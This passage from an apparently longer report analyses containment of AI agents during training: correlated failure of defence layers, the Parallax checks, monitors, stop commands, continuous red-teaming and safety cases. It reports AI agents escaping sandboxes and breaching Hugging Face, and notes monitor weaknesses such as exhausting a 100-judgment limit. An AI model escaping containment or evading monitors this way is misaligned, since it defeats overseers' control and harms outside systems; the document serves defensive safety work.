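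Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is strong enough to threaten two layers of defence. If it is, it has a 10% chance of breaking each layer; if not, it cannot break either. Each layer then has a 1% chance of failing. Even if the layers have nothing in common and the strong model's chances against them are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This is ten times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying 1% by 1%. Writing the layers in different code cannot remove this effect, because the uncertainty is about the attacker. Only measuring the model better, or building the layers with a large margin against a stronger model, reduces it.

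Layers are closer to independent when getting past each one takes a different ability. Parallax uses fixed rules, then pattern matching with a small classifier, then a second language model, and finally a person. Fokou argues that text that deceives the language model is unlikely to get past the pattern matching as well. That seems right for deception, but the automated checks all run inside the engine, so one exploitable flaw there could disable them together. Using separate machines, as in *Airlock*, would remove that particular cause of joint failure.

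A check can also reach a usage limit. By default, the second language model in Parallax judges at most 100 actions a day. Fokou writes that the system should remain safe on the earlier checks alone, but in his tests 73 of the 280 attacks passed those checks and were stopped only by the language model. If the engine relies on the earlier checks alone after reaching the limit, an attacker could use up the 100 judgments before attempting a harmful action.

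In its August report, OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully robust. It wants several independent controls for each security objective, spread across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to "simultaneously circumvent the full suite". The conclusion is reasonable, but layers do not force an attacker to defeat them all at once. An attacker has to hurry only if somebody notices the first breach and acts on it. OpenAI's agents had weeks to find one weakness, keep what they gained and look for the next.

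This is why detection and a reliable way to stop the system can be more useful than another barrier. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitors. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. Some of the monitors look for patterns in the model's internal activity, while others are language models that review its reasoning and tool use. Text written to fool the language models may not fool the monitors of internal activity, which don't read it. The replay was a favourable test, because the recorded agents had not been trying to evade these monitors and OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like.

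The stop command also needs to be independent of what it stops. On September 20 the automatic stop failed. OpenAI has since described a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each workload having its own working shutdown. The 35 seconds don't include the alert or the human decision to give the order, which take longer.

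### Testing after every change

OpenAI argues that because configurations drift, developers cannot establish a security property once and then rely on it. It says they should have their own AI agents continuously try to break the most important properties. These agents improve as models do, which partly addresses the worry that the constrained model will become more capable than its testers.

If gaps open at random times, a gap stays open for an average of half the interval between tests before the next test runs, which is three and a half days for weekly tests and 30 minutes for hourly ones. Repair adds to that time. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, so weekly tests would be too slow. Testing each change in a copy of the environment before it takes effect would be better still.

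Parallax includes a modest version of this. At every launch, before the language model receives any input, the agent process tries to write a file on the host, read a known file, open a forbidden connection and inspect the engine process. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. These probes would catch many configuration mistakes with almost no overhead. They wouldn't detect a flaw that takes an attacker hours to exploit, or a setting that changes after launch.

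OpenAI now tests with far stronger attackers. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI said in October that the teams' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks.

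Those findings are good evidence that this kind of testing works. They are also evidence against relying on standard hardening alone, since OpenAI had strong reasons to get the rebuild right. They don't show how many flaws are still undiscovered, but tracking the rate of new findings would help estimate this. If stronger testers keep finding serious flaws at the same rate, many probably remain. A falling rate is more encouraging, as long as the testers have not become weaker, less motivated or stuck on the same approaches.

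Like SandboxEscapeBench, such tests need an outer barrier in case an agent succeeds, as well as people ready to stop it.

### The argument a developer would owe

Safety engineers in other industries use *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers first define the boundary of the system they are responsible for, then argue for its safety only under stated operating conditions.

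Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use. A case for an enforcement layer has to cover adversarial use, because it must show that the layer can resist an adversary, and it has to state how capable that adversary is. An outline of such a case for a training run might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | What the developer would write |
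|---|---|
| Main claim | No agent in this run can reach a system outside the cluster, and if one gets past any layer, its run stops within 30 minutes |
| Boundary | Sandboxes, network, supporting services, monitors, stop command and the staff on call |
| Evidence about routes | A search for paths around the gate that assumes each shared service has fallen, and live probes after every change |
| Evidence about isolation | A list of the code that agents can reach, any proofs about it, and attacks by a named model with a stated budget |
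| Evidence about response | Staged violations, timed until the agent can no longer act |
| Assumptions | The hardware works as specified, nobody on the staff helps the model, and the model does not write or review the layer's code |
| Capability level | Any version of the model that is no better at exploitation than the attacking model and has at most a tenth of its budget |

The capability level is the hardest entry to justify. A benchmark can compare two models on known kinds of flaw, but the constrained model might be better at a kind nobody measured. The tenfold difference in budget is meant to cover some of that risk, but nobody knows whether it is enough. Capability also rises during training, so a statement that was true when the run began may be false a month later.

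Attack statistics alone cannot support the main claim. Even 3,000 independent test runs without an escape would show, with 95% confidence, only that the escape rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 escapes in a million training runs. Showing that the expected number of escapes in those million runs is below one would take about three million test runs without an escape. The rest of the support has to come from the structure of the system. For example, an engineer might show that the cluster has no outside connection for an agent to find. Proofs can strengthen this structural argument within the limits of their specifications and assumptions.

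The developer should also write down in advance what would void the argument:

- A new version of the model exceeds the attacking model on the agreed tests.
- Someone changes a trusted component or its settings, and the tests have not run again.
- A new flaw becomes known in a trusted component and remains unrepaired.
- Any agent, in a test or in real use, gets past a layer that the case relies on.
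- Responders miss the time limit in a staged violation.
- There is evidence that the attacking model held back.

Once any of these happens, the run should pause until the developer has repaired the argument. An escape from one layer counts even if another layer contained it, because it shows that the first layer was more likely to fail than the case assumed. The same may be true of the other layer if the two share a cause of failure. After the escape of September 20, OpenAI responded roughly as a developer should when its case is voided, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

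### OpenAI's proposal

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

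The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. After a safety analysis, developers should repeatedly attack their sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run. They should also attack every service the model could touch, including an internet cache. Other guidelines call for storing transcripts so that they cannot be changed later, live monitoring that misses few harmful actions, and a system that automatically alerts a person and pauses the run.

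These practices would supply much of the evidence in the outline above. Taking attackers from the run is especially useful because it keeps the testers' capability close to the model's current capability. But a developer would still have to state which claim each result supports and how much stronger the model can become before the result no longer holds.

The proposal also differs in scope. It covers reinforcement learning but not deployment, inside or outside the company. It includes training the model to behave well, which the outline omits because the enforcement layer has to hold when that training fails. In practice a developer can count both protections, and a model that rarely attacks is much safer behind an imperfect layer. But the two protections are not fully independent. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July attack for persistence, which probably made it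 both more likely to attack and better at it.

By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, so a safety case for the enforcement layer matters most at that stage. OpenAI may send its determinations to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight, but neither body is an outside auditor who can stop a run.

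The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September proposal would be enough, but thought that implementing it fully would put developers far ahead of present practice. Westover is more pessimistic about using safety cases to decide when a company may proceed. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and companies could keep taking risks with the auditors' approval.

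His objection is strongest against claims about what a model wants or how it will behave in new situations. The claim that a cluster has no outside connection is much easier to check, and an auditor can do so without understanding the model. The objection still applies to the capability level, where people have to decide how far one model's failed attacks are evidence about the next. If the expiry conditions mention only a "significantly more capable" model, the people who want the run to continue will probably decide what that means.
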